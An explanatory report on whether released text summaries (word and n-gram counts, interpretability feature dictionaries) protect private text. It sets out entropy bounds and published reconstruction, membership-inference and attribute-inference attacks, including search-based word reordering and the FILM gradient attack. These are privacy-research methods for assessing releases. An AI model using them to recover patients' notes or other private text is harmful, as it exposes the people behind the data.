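# Reconstructing text from n-gram counts and from shared interpretability features

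## Summaries of text, feature dictionaries and three kinds of leak

Organisations that hold text they cannot publish often release a summary instead, which is something computed from a text or from a collection of texts (a corpus). For example, a library that may not distribute a novel can release a count of how often each word occurs on each page, and a medical school that may not share its records can release a table of how often two diagnoses occur together. A summary discards part of the text, and the people who release it often rely on that loss to keep the text private.

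Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models, has added a newer kind of summary, the feature dictionary. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an existing language model, meaning it trains the model further, on patients' notes. It plans to publish a feature dictionary so that outside researchers can inspect the resulting model. The dictionary lists several thousand patterns, called features, that the model has learned to detect, each with a label such as "reflux with gastritis" and some statistics. The notes stay in the hospital. When the privacy officer objects, the researchers reply that features are only summaries. Whether that is a good reply depends on which parts of the dictionary the hospital releases and what an outsider already has.

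Real projects come close to this. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) built a feature dictionary for a small model they had trained on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. That model works on diagnosis codes, not prose. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on prose, using 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of American family doctors, to measure what it would reveal. The hospital's plan amounts to building a feature dictionary for this second model.

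### Word counts and n-gram counts

Word counts are the oldest and simplest of these summaries. For example, an obstetric record might contain the sentence "the mother was positive and the baby was negative". Its bag of words lists each word and how many times it occurs, but not the word order: "the" and "was" twice each, and "mother", "positive", "and", "baby" and "negative" once each.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so n-gram counts preserve a little of the word order. The sentence has eight bigrams (runs of two), each occurring once: "the mother", "mother was", "was positive", "positive and", "and the", "the baby", "baby was", "was negative". Swapping "mother" and "baby" gives a sentence with the same eight bigrams, so a reader who has only the bigram counts cannot tell which of the two tested positive. Trigrams (runs of three) show that it was the mother, since "mother was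 positive" is one of them, and the sentence's seven trigrams fit together in only one order.

A summary's consistent texts are the texts that would produce exactly that summary. The bigram counts above have two consistent texts, the trigram counts have one, and the bag of words has a great many. An attacker can judge some consistent texts more likely than others. If the test was for HIV, a positive baby with a negative mother would be very unusual, because babies who have HIV nearly always caught it from their mothers. Someone who knows this can make a good guess from the bigram counts alone. Background knowledge is what an attacker knows before seeing the summary, including the probabilities a language model assigns to texts.

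Copyright is one reason to release word counts instead of text. HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books, does not offer its copyright-protected texts for download, and the HathiTrust Research Center's *Derived datasets* page presents data computed from the books as a substitute. The main dataset covers about 17.1 million volumes, according to a guide by Ohio University Libraries, and gives the count of every word on every page. The Center's explainer, *What are extracted features?*, calls this a bag of words and describes it as compliant with US copyright law. These "features" are word counts, unrelated to the features inside a language model. The files hold more than a bag of words, because they also split each word's count by part of speech and record the first and last character of every line. The line characters help identify poetry, but they also give a small clue to the order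 of the words.

Releasing counts instead of text has some legal support. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, cite a 2014 US appeals court ruling in the Authors Guild's suit against HathiTrust. The court held that showing how many times a search term appears on each page is fair use, while displaying the text itself might not be. Hessel and Schofield also see a practical reason to release counts, since for many purposes they are nearly as good as the text. A language model they trained to detect offensive posts scored 84.1 on F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) with the words in order and 83.4 with the words shuffled. They warn that shuffled words can be at least partly put back in order.

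Sensitive records are the other reason. Finlayson, LePendu and Shah (2014), in *Building the graph of medicine from millions of clinical narratives*, published counts of how often pairs of medical concepts occur together in 20 million clinical notes from Stanford's hospitals. Ta, Dumontier and colleagues (2018), in *Columbia Open Health Data*, published similar counts from the records of 5.4 million patients, but left out every concept with a count of ten or less and added random noise to the rest. They credit these two steps with "eliminating risks to patient privacy". This is a strong claim, and it differs from the hospital researchers' because it rests on protections added to the counts, not on the fact that counting discards detail.

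### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation depends on the surrounding text as well as the token, so the activation for "negative" at the end of the obstetric sentence may change if "mother" and "baby" swap places.

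Activations are hard to read directly. One position in the vector often responds to several unrelated things; Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single unit that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to untangle this. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, which it draws from a large learned set. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use for Google's Gemma 3 models, with the symbols simplified, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

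f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned in training. The function σ keeps each entry that exceeds a learned threshold and sets the others to zero. A feature is a direction, given by one column of D, together with a rule for when it is active, given by the matching row of E, its entry in b and its threshold. The feature dictionary is the full set of features. It normally contains many more features than the activation has entries. For example, Antal and colleagues used 4,096 features for activations of 256 numbers.

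Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the true activation. The second counts the active features, and the constant λ sets how heavily training penalises each one. Earlier work, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), penalised the total strength of the features instead of their number. With either penalty, only a small fraction of the features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

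The list of features active on a token, with their strengths, is its feature code. A document has a code for each of its tokens, or a single pooled code if someone averages over them. What the code misses, x − x̂, is the residual, and its size differs enormously between dictionaries. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries it could hold up to 35% of the variance of the activations. In Antal and colleagues' it held less than 0.3%. So if the hospital's dictionary resembles the medical one, the autoencoder will throw away very little, at least by this measure. (Variance is not the same thing as information. A patient's surname might account for a tiny share of it.)

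Some features detect particular tokens rather than abstract concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a model of hospital records and found that first-layer features were near-perfect detectors of particular tokens, with 45.7% of them tied to a single token. By layer 6 that share had dropped to 0.5%, and a typical feature covered about 30 kinds of token. A pooled code from the first layer of such a model is therefore close to a bag of words, and a sequence of codes, one for each token in order, would be closer to a transcript.

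A probe keeps much less information than a feature code. It is a simple classifier that predicts one property from an activation, typically using a score of the form w·x + a, where training chooses the weights w and the constant a. Antal and colleagues trained one to identify patients whose prescriptions suggested treatment-resistant depression. They fed it reconstructed activations, and since the decoder only adds up directions, they could rewrite the score exactly as a weighted sum of feature strengths. Each probe releases one number, compared with dozens for a feature code, but a hospital that ran a thousand probes on the same note would release a thousand numbers about it.

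### What a dictionary release contains

In practice, "releasing a dictionary" means releasing several parts, which differ in how much text each number or phrase is based on.

| Item | What it is | One document or the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | The matrices and vectors E, D, b and c, with the thresholds | Corpus |
| Labels | A short description of each feature | Usually the few documents on which the feature is strongest; sometimes corpus statistics |
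| Top-activating snippets | Verbatim passages on which the feature is strongest | One document each, after a search through the corpus |
| Activation frequencies | The share of tokens, documents or patients on which a feature is active | Corpus |
| Co-activation counts | How often two features are active together | Corpus |
| Per-document codes | The feature code of a particular document | One document |

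Most of this is routine for models trained on public text. McDougall and colleagues released their weights publicly. The website Neuronpedia hosts a page for each feature, and its guide to *SAE Features* lists what each page contains, including statistics, top activations and an explanation that a language model writes from those activations. Neuronpedia also offers all its data through a public interface, according to its *API and Exports* page, so an outsider can collect it with a script.

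The text behind a feature page need not be the text that trained the model. For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two open datasets and had the models write the replies. One Neuronpedia page for such a dictionary lists its source as 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from the same two datasets. A snippet from a prompt that is already public reveals nothing new. The hospital could likewise build its feature pages from public or invented notes, but using the real notes is the obvious choice and the most informative for researchers.

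Antal and colleagues' release plan roughly matches what the table suggests. They plan to release cards that describe, in aggregate, each feature active at more than 100 positions in the data, where UK Biobank's policy permits and after privacy checks. They will not release participants' timelines or the feature activity linked to individual participants. A language model generated the feature labels from the aggregate cards, not from passages of anyone's record.

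Still, a statistic computed from the corpus does not necessarily reveal anything about an individual. One of Antal and colleagues' features, for reflux in patients who also have gastritis or a related condition, was active in 19,291 participants, and its frequency gives no information about any one of them. Other features can draw most of their activity from a handful of people, and the cards include a measure to detect this. The number of people behind a threshold of 100 positions also depends on the data. The median participant in UK Biobank had eight recorded diagnoses, so 100 positions will normally come from many people. Ronaghi and colleagues' notes average more than 2,600 tokens each, so a feature could pass the same threshold within a single note.

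### Reconstruction, membership inference and attribute inference

The privacy officer's worry that someone might get from the dictionary back to a patient covers three outcomes. A release can be safe against one and still be highly vulnerable to another.

Reconstruction means recovering all or part of a text's wording. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term for recovering an individual's data from released aggregates, and traces the idea to work on simple statistics, well before language models. In a medical example, Ronaghi and colleagues gave their model a patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice, and had it write a note. In 95.9% of cases, the output contained a run of at least 30 tokens copied from that patient's real notes. However, 36% of the copied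 tokens were unrevealing boilerplate, such as standard lists of symptoms that the patient did not have.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. It can expose private information even though the attacker must already have the text or something like it. NIST gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned on health records. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it, and guessed "member" when the answer was more predictable to the model. The attack barely worked, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member) of 0.54, compared with 0.50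 for random guessing.

Attribute inference means learning a fact about a person or document without recovering the wording. The bag of words for the obstetric sentence already allows some of this, because it shows that somebody tested positive. Ronaghi and colleagues measured it by checking whether the notes their model wrote disclosed a sensitive diagnosis, in whatever words. With the same appointment details as before, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the scores were lower by 0.29 and 0.32. This comparison matters because a model can guess a good deal about a person from age and sex alone, and a correct guess is not a leak from the training data.

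NIST also lists property inference, an attack that recovers facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with some condition. Publishing a dictionary with activation frequencies comes close to disclosing such facts deliberately. The hospital may object for commercial reasons, but these facts don't expose any individual patient unless the group is very small.

All of these experiments were direct attacks on a language model, not on a feature dictionary. They show what each kind of leak looks like, but they don't show that the hospital's release would leak in these ways.

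### What the attacker holds

The weakest attacker has only the summary and general background knowledge. This case is realistic for word counts but odd for a feature dictionary, because the encoder takes activations as input and only the model can produce them. An outsider with E and D but no model cannot compute the code of any sentence.

An outsider who also has access to the model can try out candidate sentences and keep those whose codes match a released one. NIST distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send in text and see the output. McDougall and colleagues' dictionaries describe models whose weights are public, so everyone has white-box access to both. Neuronpedia offers something in between, since visitors can enter their own text and see how strongly a feature responds. Either kind of access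 is enough to test candidate sentences. Antal and colleagues say they will release code and feature cards but do not mention trained weights. Without the weights, most outsiders could not do this.

The attacker may also hold related text or facts about the target. Ronaghi and colleagues tested how much this helps by repeating their test with the same model and the same patients, varying only what the attacker knew. When the attacker knew a patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children, the average AUC across six diagnoses was 0.53, hardly better than chance. A name and a partial list of medications raised it to 0.59. The appointment details, which a billing clerk routinely sees and a relative could learn by opening the reminder letter, raised it to 0.74.

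## How many texts fit the same summary

A summary hides a text's wording only to the extent that other texts the attacker would find believable have the same summary. Fillmore, Goldberg and Zhu (2008), in *Document Recovery from Bag-of-Word Indices*, call the set of texts consistent with a summary the feasible set. For word counts, it contains every ordering of the words. They found recovery easiest from short documents and from bigram counts, which they attribute to the small feasible set in both cases. But the size of the set alone can mislead, because an attacker may find some of its texts much more likely than others. For example, two texts are consistent with the bigram counts of the obstetric sentence, but an attacker may be 99% sure which one is right.

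### Entropy before and after a release

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that takes these odds into account. If p(x) is the probability that an attacker gives to a text x, the attacker's uncertainty about the text X, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Two equally likely texts make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and each further doubling adds another bit. Unequal odds lower the figure. At 99 to 1, the two obstetric sentences make only 0.08 bits. The probabilities are the attacker's own, so a patient's sister and a stranger can face different entropies for the same note.

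Now let S be a summary that a fixed rule computes from X, with no randomness. Then

H(X) = H(S) + H(X|S)

H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about the text before the release. H(S) is the attacker's uncertainty, also before the release, about what the summary will contain, and it equals the amount of information the release reveals. The conditional entropy, H(X|S), is the uncertainty about the text that remains after the release. It is the average entropy of the set of texts consistent with each possible summary, with more weight given to more likely summaries.

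The identity holds because anyone who knows the text can work out the summary. Learning the summary and then the rest of the text therefore comes to the same thing as learning the text, with nothing counted twice. (It does not hold for noisy counts like those of Ta and colleagues, since the same records could have produced a different table.)

The privacy officer needs to know how large H(X|S) is for each person who might try to reconstruct a patient's note. The hospital researchers' statement that features are only summaries amounts to the claim that H(X|S) is above zero, which is true of almost any summary, including a copy of the note with the commas removed.

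### Eleven words in 415,800 orders

Take the sentence "the nurse called the doctor and the doctor called the lawyer". Its bag of words has "the" four times, "called" and "doctor" twice each, and "nurse", "and" and "lawyer" once each. Eleven different words could stand in 11! = 39,916,800 orders. Exchanging one "the" for another changes nothing, so we divide by 4! for "the", and by 2! each for "called" and "doctor":

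11! / (4! · 2! · 2!) = 415,800

If all these orders were equally likely, the attacker's uncertainty would be log₂ 415,800, or 18.7 bits. But nearly all of them are gibberish, such as "called the and doctor the the lawyer called nurse doctor the". An attacker who knows English will look first at orders that follow the pattern "the … called the … and the … called the …". Filling the four gaps with "nurse", "lawyer" and two copies of "doctor" gives 4!/2! = 12 orders. A few other orders are also grammatical, such as "the nurse and the doctor called the lawyer the doctor called".

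Suppose a language model gives those 12 orders 90% of the probability, in equal shares, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 415,788. The entropy then falls from 18.7 bits to 5.6. Even 5.6 bits overstates the attacker's difficulty, because 2.2 of them come from the 415,788 orders that an attacker wouldn't bother to guess.

Real models concentrate their probability at least this strongly. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 Small, a weak model by current standards, 43 tokens of ordinary text followed by seven more tokens in unknown order. They scored all 5,040 possible orders of the seven, and the true order ranked first in 83% of cases. By Fano's inequality, that success rate means the average uncertainty about the order is at most about 2.75 bits, compared with 12.3 bits if every order were equally likely.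 The test somewhat overstates the model's ability, since the passages came from a re-creation of its own training data.

Much cruder models can also restore word order. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to unscramble sentences of up to ten words without any surrounding text. The order the model rated most probable was exactly right for 24 of 38 sentences and kept the meaning of 8 more. Longer sentences have too many possible orders to score one by one, so an attacker needs a search algorithm.

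The word order a model rates most likely can also be fluent but wrong. Whitammer and colleagues shuffled a Wikipedia sentence about an essay in which Mao Zedong developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin. In the order their program found most likely, Marx and Lenin developed a thesis of Mao's. Grammar rules out most of the 415,800 orders in the phone-call example, but it does little to determine who called whom, and in a medical or legal record that may be the sensitive part.

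### Longer texts

The number of possible orders grows very fast with length. For 1,000 different words it is 1000!, and log₂(1000!) is about 8,530 bits. The entropy of English sets a second limit on how much protection unknown word order can give, because H(X|S) can never exceed H(X).

Claude Shannon first estimated that entropy by having people guess the next character of a text, and got roughly 1 bit per character, or about 6 bits per word at six characters per word, counting the space. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama-3.3-70B instead of people and got 3.7 bits per token on 925 stories, which they consider consistent with Shannon's figure. Other methods give similar results. Montemurro and Zanette (2011), in *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, used a compression-based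 method and got 5.7 bits per word for English books. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites a language model result of 4.55 bits per word.

The table compares the two limits, with 5 bits per word as a round figure for English.

| Words in the text | Orders if all words differ, in bits | The same, per word | English at 5 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 2.2 | 50 |
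| 100 | 525 | 5.2 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8.5 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 118,000 | 11.8 | 50,000 |

Real texts repeat words, which reduces the number of distinct orders. If "the" occurs 60 times in a 1,000-word note, that alone removes 272 bits. Montemurro and Zanette allowed for repeats in 5,112 English texts averaging 67,000 words, and found that specifying the order would take 9.1 bits per word if all orders were equally likely. This is 3.4 bits per word more than their 5.7 bits, and the difference measures how much the regularities of English word order reduce the possibilities. The difference was between 3.0 and 3.6 bits per word in the seven other languages they studied, which included Finnish, Chinese and Sumerian.

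For a ten-word sentence, the number of possible word orders sets the tighter limit on how much information stays hidden. At most 22 of the sentence's 50 or so bits can lie in the order, so at least 28 lie in the choice of words, which a bag of words reveals completely. Beyond roughly 100 words, the entropy of English sets the tighter limit. A 1,000-word note contains at most about 5,000 bits, and releasing the counts leaves 5,000 minus whatever they reveal.

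Better models lower these limits further. The entropy that a model measures is an upper bound on the true value, because a poor predictor makes a text look less predictable than it is. The measured entropy also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that for web pages and Wikipedia, the uncertainty per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context. As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. An average of 5 bits per word can therefore include some words that the attacker can fill in with near certainty and others that are hard to guess.

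Even so, exact recovery of a long document from a single bag of words is very unlikely, because small uncertainties multiply. If an attacker places each word correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 1,000 words of a document right is about 5 in 10²³. But the attacker still gets 950 of the words right on average, so the chance of a perfect copy is a very poor measure of how much leaks.

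The publisher can change the amount of protection by choosing how much text to count at a time. Specifying the order of 1,000 different words takes about 8,530 bits if they are counted in one bag, 5,250 if they are split into ten bags of 100, and 2,180 if they are split into a hundred bags of ten. HathiTrust counts words page by page, which reveals more about their order than one count for the whole book would.

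### The chance of guessing right first time

Entropy is an average over all the consistent texts, but an attacker with one guess will simply choose the likeliest. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in their lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow*, give the probability that this guess is right, averaged over the possible summaries:

V(X|S) = Σ p(s) · max p(x|s)

The sum runs over summaries s, and the maximum is over the texts x consistent with each one. The min-entropy expresses the same quantity in bits:

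H_min(X|S) = −log₂ V(X|S)

In the phone-call example, each of the 12 favoured orders has a probability of 7.5%, so the attacker's first guess is right about one time in 13. Converting the entropy of 5.6 bits into odds of one in 2^5.6 would give one in 47, which understates the attacker's chance.

The gap can be much wider. *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, by Tóth, Hornák and Vajda, is about attackers who try to identify the sender of an anonymous message, but its arithmetic also applies to texts. Suppose one summary has 20 consistent texts, all equally likely. A second has 101, one with a probability of 50% and the other hundred with 0.5% each. Both have an entropy of 4.32 bits, but the attacker's first guess is right 5% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Splitting the other 50% among more candidates can raise the entropy without limit, while the attacker is still right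 half the time. Tóth and colleagues prove that entropy is never lower than min-entropy, so a guarantee of high min-entropy also guarantees high entropy. If a privacy officer can have only one of the two figures, min-entropy is the better choice.

Averaging over documents can hide just as much. Gaboardi and Stoughton compare two programs that handle a secret number, which we can assume is 64 bits long, with all values equally likely. One program publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes a 1. The other always publishes the last 9 bits. The conditional entropy is 55.8 bits for the first program and 55 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. Yet the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second leaves an attacker a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it. Word counts for a hospital's notes could behave like the first program. Most of the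 notes might be long enough that the counts don't reveal their exact wording, but a note that reads "HIV test positive" has only six possible word orders, all of which reveal the same test result.

All this assumes that the attacker wants the exact text. Gaboardi and Stoughton's slides also cover attackers with other aims, using a gain function that scores each guess by how useful it would be. For example, an attacker may want to know only whether the doctor called the lawyer. The doctor calls the lawyer in 4 of the 12 favoured orders, so this guess is right about 30% of the time, four times as often as a guess at the whole sentence.

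### Names and account numbers

Word counts hide only the order of the words. Anything a single word reveals by itself is part of H(S), the information that the release gives away. For example, an account number of eight random digits holds 26.6 bits, and no language model could guess it. But if the number appears in the note as one word, the word counts include it with its digits in order, so all 26.6 bits become public. Shuffling the words therefore doesn't protect such a string, however hard it is to guess.

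Identifiers are also easy to find because they are rare in other texts. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* describes software that removes patients' identifiers from medical notes. Patients' names and record numbers hardly ever occur in published medical articles, so a word's frequency in those articles is a strong clue to whether it is an identifier. Using that frequency and the word's part of speech, the software caught 92% of identifiers. An attacker could use the same method to pick identifiers out of a list of counts. A plain bag of words doesn't include the parts of speech this method uses, but HathiTrust's files do.

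Research on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change what is released, runs into the same problem. *N-grams Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2021) calculates how far one user can shift a set of word statistics, and finds that it depends mostly on rare words, because a single user may have contributed a large share of their counts. To limit this effect, it gives less weight to words that few users have typed. *Differentially Private Set Union* (2020) goes further, recognizing that even a list of words without counts can expose the people who wrote them.

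Word counts lose some information about identifiers that span several words. If a note mentions both Maria Lopez and Daniel Reyes, the counts do not show which first name goes with which surname. An account number typed as two different groups of four digits could be either of two numbers, because the counts do not show which group came first. A tokenizer may split the number into more pieces, but three different pieces have only six possible orders, so token counts would hide 2.6 of the 26.6 bits in an eight-digit number.

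Leaving out rare words, as Ta and colleagues did with rare medical concepts, works better, but only if the cutoff is based on the number of patients rather than the number of occurrences.

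## Recovering a document from its word counts

Fillmore and colleagues built a program in 2008 that searches for the most likely order of a document's words. They were worried about the indexes that desktop search tools, e-mail programs and databases keep of people's files, and about the release of some text classifiers. These classifiers work by comparing a new document with some of their training documents, so the file that stores the classifier also stores those documents as word counts. Two popular packages, SVMlight and LIBSVM, wrote the counts in readable form, so anyone who received the classifier could read them.

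### A search for the likeliest order

The program builds a text from left to right and keeps a long list of unfinished attempts. With the phone-call sentence, one attempt might be "the nurse called", which leaves "the" three times, "doctor" twice, and "called", "and" and "lawyer" once each. At each step the program takes the most promising attempt, extends it with each of the remaining words to make new attempts such as "the nurse called the" and "the nurse called doctor", and puts these back on the list. Computer scientists call this method A* search.

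To decide which attempt is most promising, the program adds two scores, g and h. The score g measures how likely the words placed so far are:

g = Σ log p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₄ … wᵢ₋₁)

The probabilities come from Google's table of how often runs of up to five words occur on the web. If the table contains "the nurse called the doctor", the probability of "doctor" is the count of that run divided by the count of "the nurse called the". If the table doesn't contain the run, the program drops the earliest word and tries the shorter run, multiplying the result by 0.4 each time.

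Every added word lowers g, so a search that used g alone would favour attempts that had barely started. The score h corrects for this by estimating how well the remaining words will do. The first version of h is deliberately optimistic. For each word w, the program works out s*(w), an upper limit on the probability of w after any four words whatever, and then sums over the words not yet placed:

h = Σ log s*(w)

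Since h never underestimates how much the remaining words can add to the score, no unfinished ordering can overtake the first one that uses all the words. That first complete ordering is therefore the most likely one according to the model.

This guarantee requires a list that can grow without limit, and in practice the computer often ran out of memory first. The program therefore has to prune the list when it gets too long. Discarding the attempts with the lowest g + h worked badly, because the optimistic estimate is too generous to attempts that have hardly begun, so the longest ones tended to be discarded. Discarding the shortest attempts first raised the average score on single medical sentences from 0.33 to 0.60, out of a maximum of 1. Ranking attempts by their average score per word did nearly as well, but took more than a day, compared with about an hour for the shortest-first rule.

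Pruning removes the guarantee, so there is little reason to keep h optimistic. Fillmore and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, the second time replacing s*(w) with the highest probability each word had reached in the first run. This raised the score for 16-sentence texts from 0.19 to 0.30 but made no difference for single sentences.

### What the 2008 program recovered

The test documents were 20 each of medical case studies, declassified CIA papers, e-mails from the energy company Enron, companies' annual reports and phone call transcripts. The table shows one medical sentence and the program's reconstructions of it from three kinds of summary.

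| Version | Sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | He was not wearing a helmet and was seen unconscious when paramedics arrived. | 1 |
| Recovered from full word counts | He was unconscious when paramedics arrived and was seen not wearing a helmet. | 0.48 |
| Recovered from a list of the words, without counts | He was not wearing a helmet and was unconscious when paramedics arrived. seen. | 0.74 |
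| Recovered from counts that leave out common words | He was seen wearing a helmet was not unconscious when paramedics arrived. | 0.45 |

BLEU is a score from machine translation that compares runs of one to four words in two texts. The sentence recovered from full counts has all 14 of the original's words (counting the full stop), 9 of its 13 pairs, 5 of its 12 runs of three and 2 of its 11 runs of four. BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, with a penalty if the recovered text is shorter than the original.

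The sentence with a BLEU of 0.48 preserves all the medical facts, but the one with 0.45 wrongly says that the patient wore a helmet and was not unconscious. A BLEU score is therefore a rough measure of how much wording an attacker recovers, but a very poor guide to whether the attacker ends up believing something true. Fillmore and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to learn something from the recovered text.

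To see how length matters, they cut runs of consecutive sentences from the documents. These are the average BLEU scores:

| Sentences | Medical, full counts | Medical, no counts | Medical, common words left out | Phone calls, full counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

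The medical case studies averaged only eight sentences and 153 words, so most of the "20-sentence" medical texts are whole documents of about that length. This helps explain why the medical scores hardly change between the last two rows.

Full counts give the attacker every word in the document, which inflates BLEU. Excluding single-word matches, a score of 0.58 corresponds to getting roughly 48% of the runs of two to four words right, and 0.28 to roughly 18%. A simple program that always added the most likely next word scored 0.08 on both single medical sentences and whole documents. The search therefore recovered a good deal of phrasing from a whole case study but did not come close to reproducing it.

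Leaving out information made recovery harder, but a publisher could not always rely on this protection. If the summary only lists which words occur, the program must also guess how long the text was. When Fillmore and colleagues supplied the true length of a single medical sentence, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.56, almost as high as with full counts. Dropping the counts had therefore protected short texts mainly by hiding their length, which a publisher might well release in another column of the same table. For whole documents, knowing the length made almost no difference.

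Leaving out common words ("stopwords", here a list of 57) hurt the recovery of single sentences more, because the program had to infer which words were missing and where they went. It recovered "She also had some breathlessness" exactly from the full counts, but produced "We have had some breathlessness" when the common words were left out. The output still names the symptom because "breathlessness" is not common enough to be on the list.

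### Learning word order from counts alone

The 2008 program took its knowledge of English from the web. An attacker can also learn something about word order from the release itself, if it covers enough documents. Zhu, Goldberg and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Bigrams from Unigrams*, demonstrate this with a toy language that has two words, A and B, and documents that are all three words long. Suppose a document begins with A with probability r, A follows A with probability p, and B follows B with probability q. Three As can come in only one order, so a share rp² of the documents will have that bag of words. Similarly, a share (1 − r)q² will have three Bs. Two As and a B could have been AAB, ABA or BAA, so their share is

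rp(1 − p) + r(1 − p)(1 − q) + (1 − r)(1 − q)p

If the three shares in a very large release are 20.25%, 18.75% and 37.25%, the equations give r = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. The attacker now knows that A is usually followed by A, without having seen any two words in order.

Real languages have far too many words for exact equations, so Zhu and colleagues start with a rough guess about which words follow which, based only on how often two words occur in the same document. They use the guess to judge which orderings of each bag of words are likely, count the word pairs in those orderings, update the guess and repeat. On fragments of phone calls with a vocabulary of 500 words, the method revealed that "I" tends to come before "mean", "guess" and "think". It could also turn "it's probably out there else something" into "it's probably something else out there".

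The gain was small, however. The method restored 31.0% of the fragments exactly, compared with 30.2% for the rough guess it started from, and the fragments averaged fewer than four words. For ordinary English, an attacker would do better with any decent language model. The method might still help with the abbreviations and stock phrases of one clinic, which a general model may never have seen.

### Better models and more context

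Later researchers mostly studied word ordering as a test of language models rather than as an attack. *Word Ordering Without Syntax* (2016) reports that a neural language model with no built-in grammar beat a leading grammar-based system by 11.5 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, although building a sentence from its words had seemed to require explicit knowledge of grammar.

When a search returns the wrong order, either it missed the order that the model rates highest or the model itself prefers a wrong one. For single sentences, the model had become the main obstacle by 2021. The program of Whitammer and colleagues starts from a random order, cuts it in three to five places, rearranges the pieces and keeps the change if GPT-2 finds the result more likely. It repeats this until nothing improves, which took about 28,000 scored candidates per sentence. On 2,416 sentences from the Wall Street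 Journal it reached a BLEU of 50.0 out of 100, and the best left-to-right search reached 47.1. (Newspaper sentences are a different test from medical ones, so this does not mean that GPT-2 did worse than the 2008 program.)

On average, GPT-2 assigned slightly higher probability to the word orders this program found than to the journalists' own sentences, so a more thorough search would have helped little. Larger versions of GPT-2 did help, raising the score to as much as 54.6.

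Another approach is to train a model to put words in order by showing it many shuffled sentences with their originals. In *On the Role of Pre-trained Language Models in Word Ordering*, Ou, Zhang and Zhang (2022) did this with BART, a model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, and substantially improved on earlier results. Models trained for ordering did much better than models that only score sentences when the search could consider only a few candidates at a time, but this advantage disappeared as the number of candidates grew. When the trained model could output any word, it left out some of the words it had been given, so a good attack has to restrict the model to those words and make sure it uses them all.

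The same year, a real attack combined these methods. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each sends only gradients, the numbers that describe how its data would change the model. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an eavesdropper can still learn from the gradients which words were in the data, though not how often each occurred. This is because the model stores a row of numbers for each word, and only the rows for words in the current batch change. The paper's attack, FILM, searches for a likely sentence made of those words and then rearranges its pieces as Whitammer's program does. Penalising repeated word pairs provided most of the benefit that the missing counts would have given.

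FILM's recovery was nearly perfect when a batch held one sentence. With up to 128 sentences in a batch, their words were mixed together and the attack recovered only parts of the text. In its best result at that size, it reproduced most of a sentence about Enron's removal of its chief financial officer, including the name and the official inquiry, but changed a cost of $35 million to "more than $1 billion".

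FILM also worked better when the model had already trained on the private text. The average overlap between the reconstructed and original sentences (measured by the longest sequence of words they share, in order) was 0.41 with the public version of GPT-2 and 0.53 after training. This suggests that the hospital's own fine-tuned model would reorder its notes better than a public one. The attack was easy to stop by starting from the public model and leaving the rows for individual words unchanged during training, which hid the word list completely and hardly affected the model's quality.

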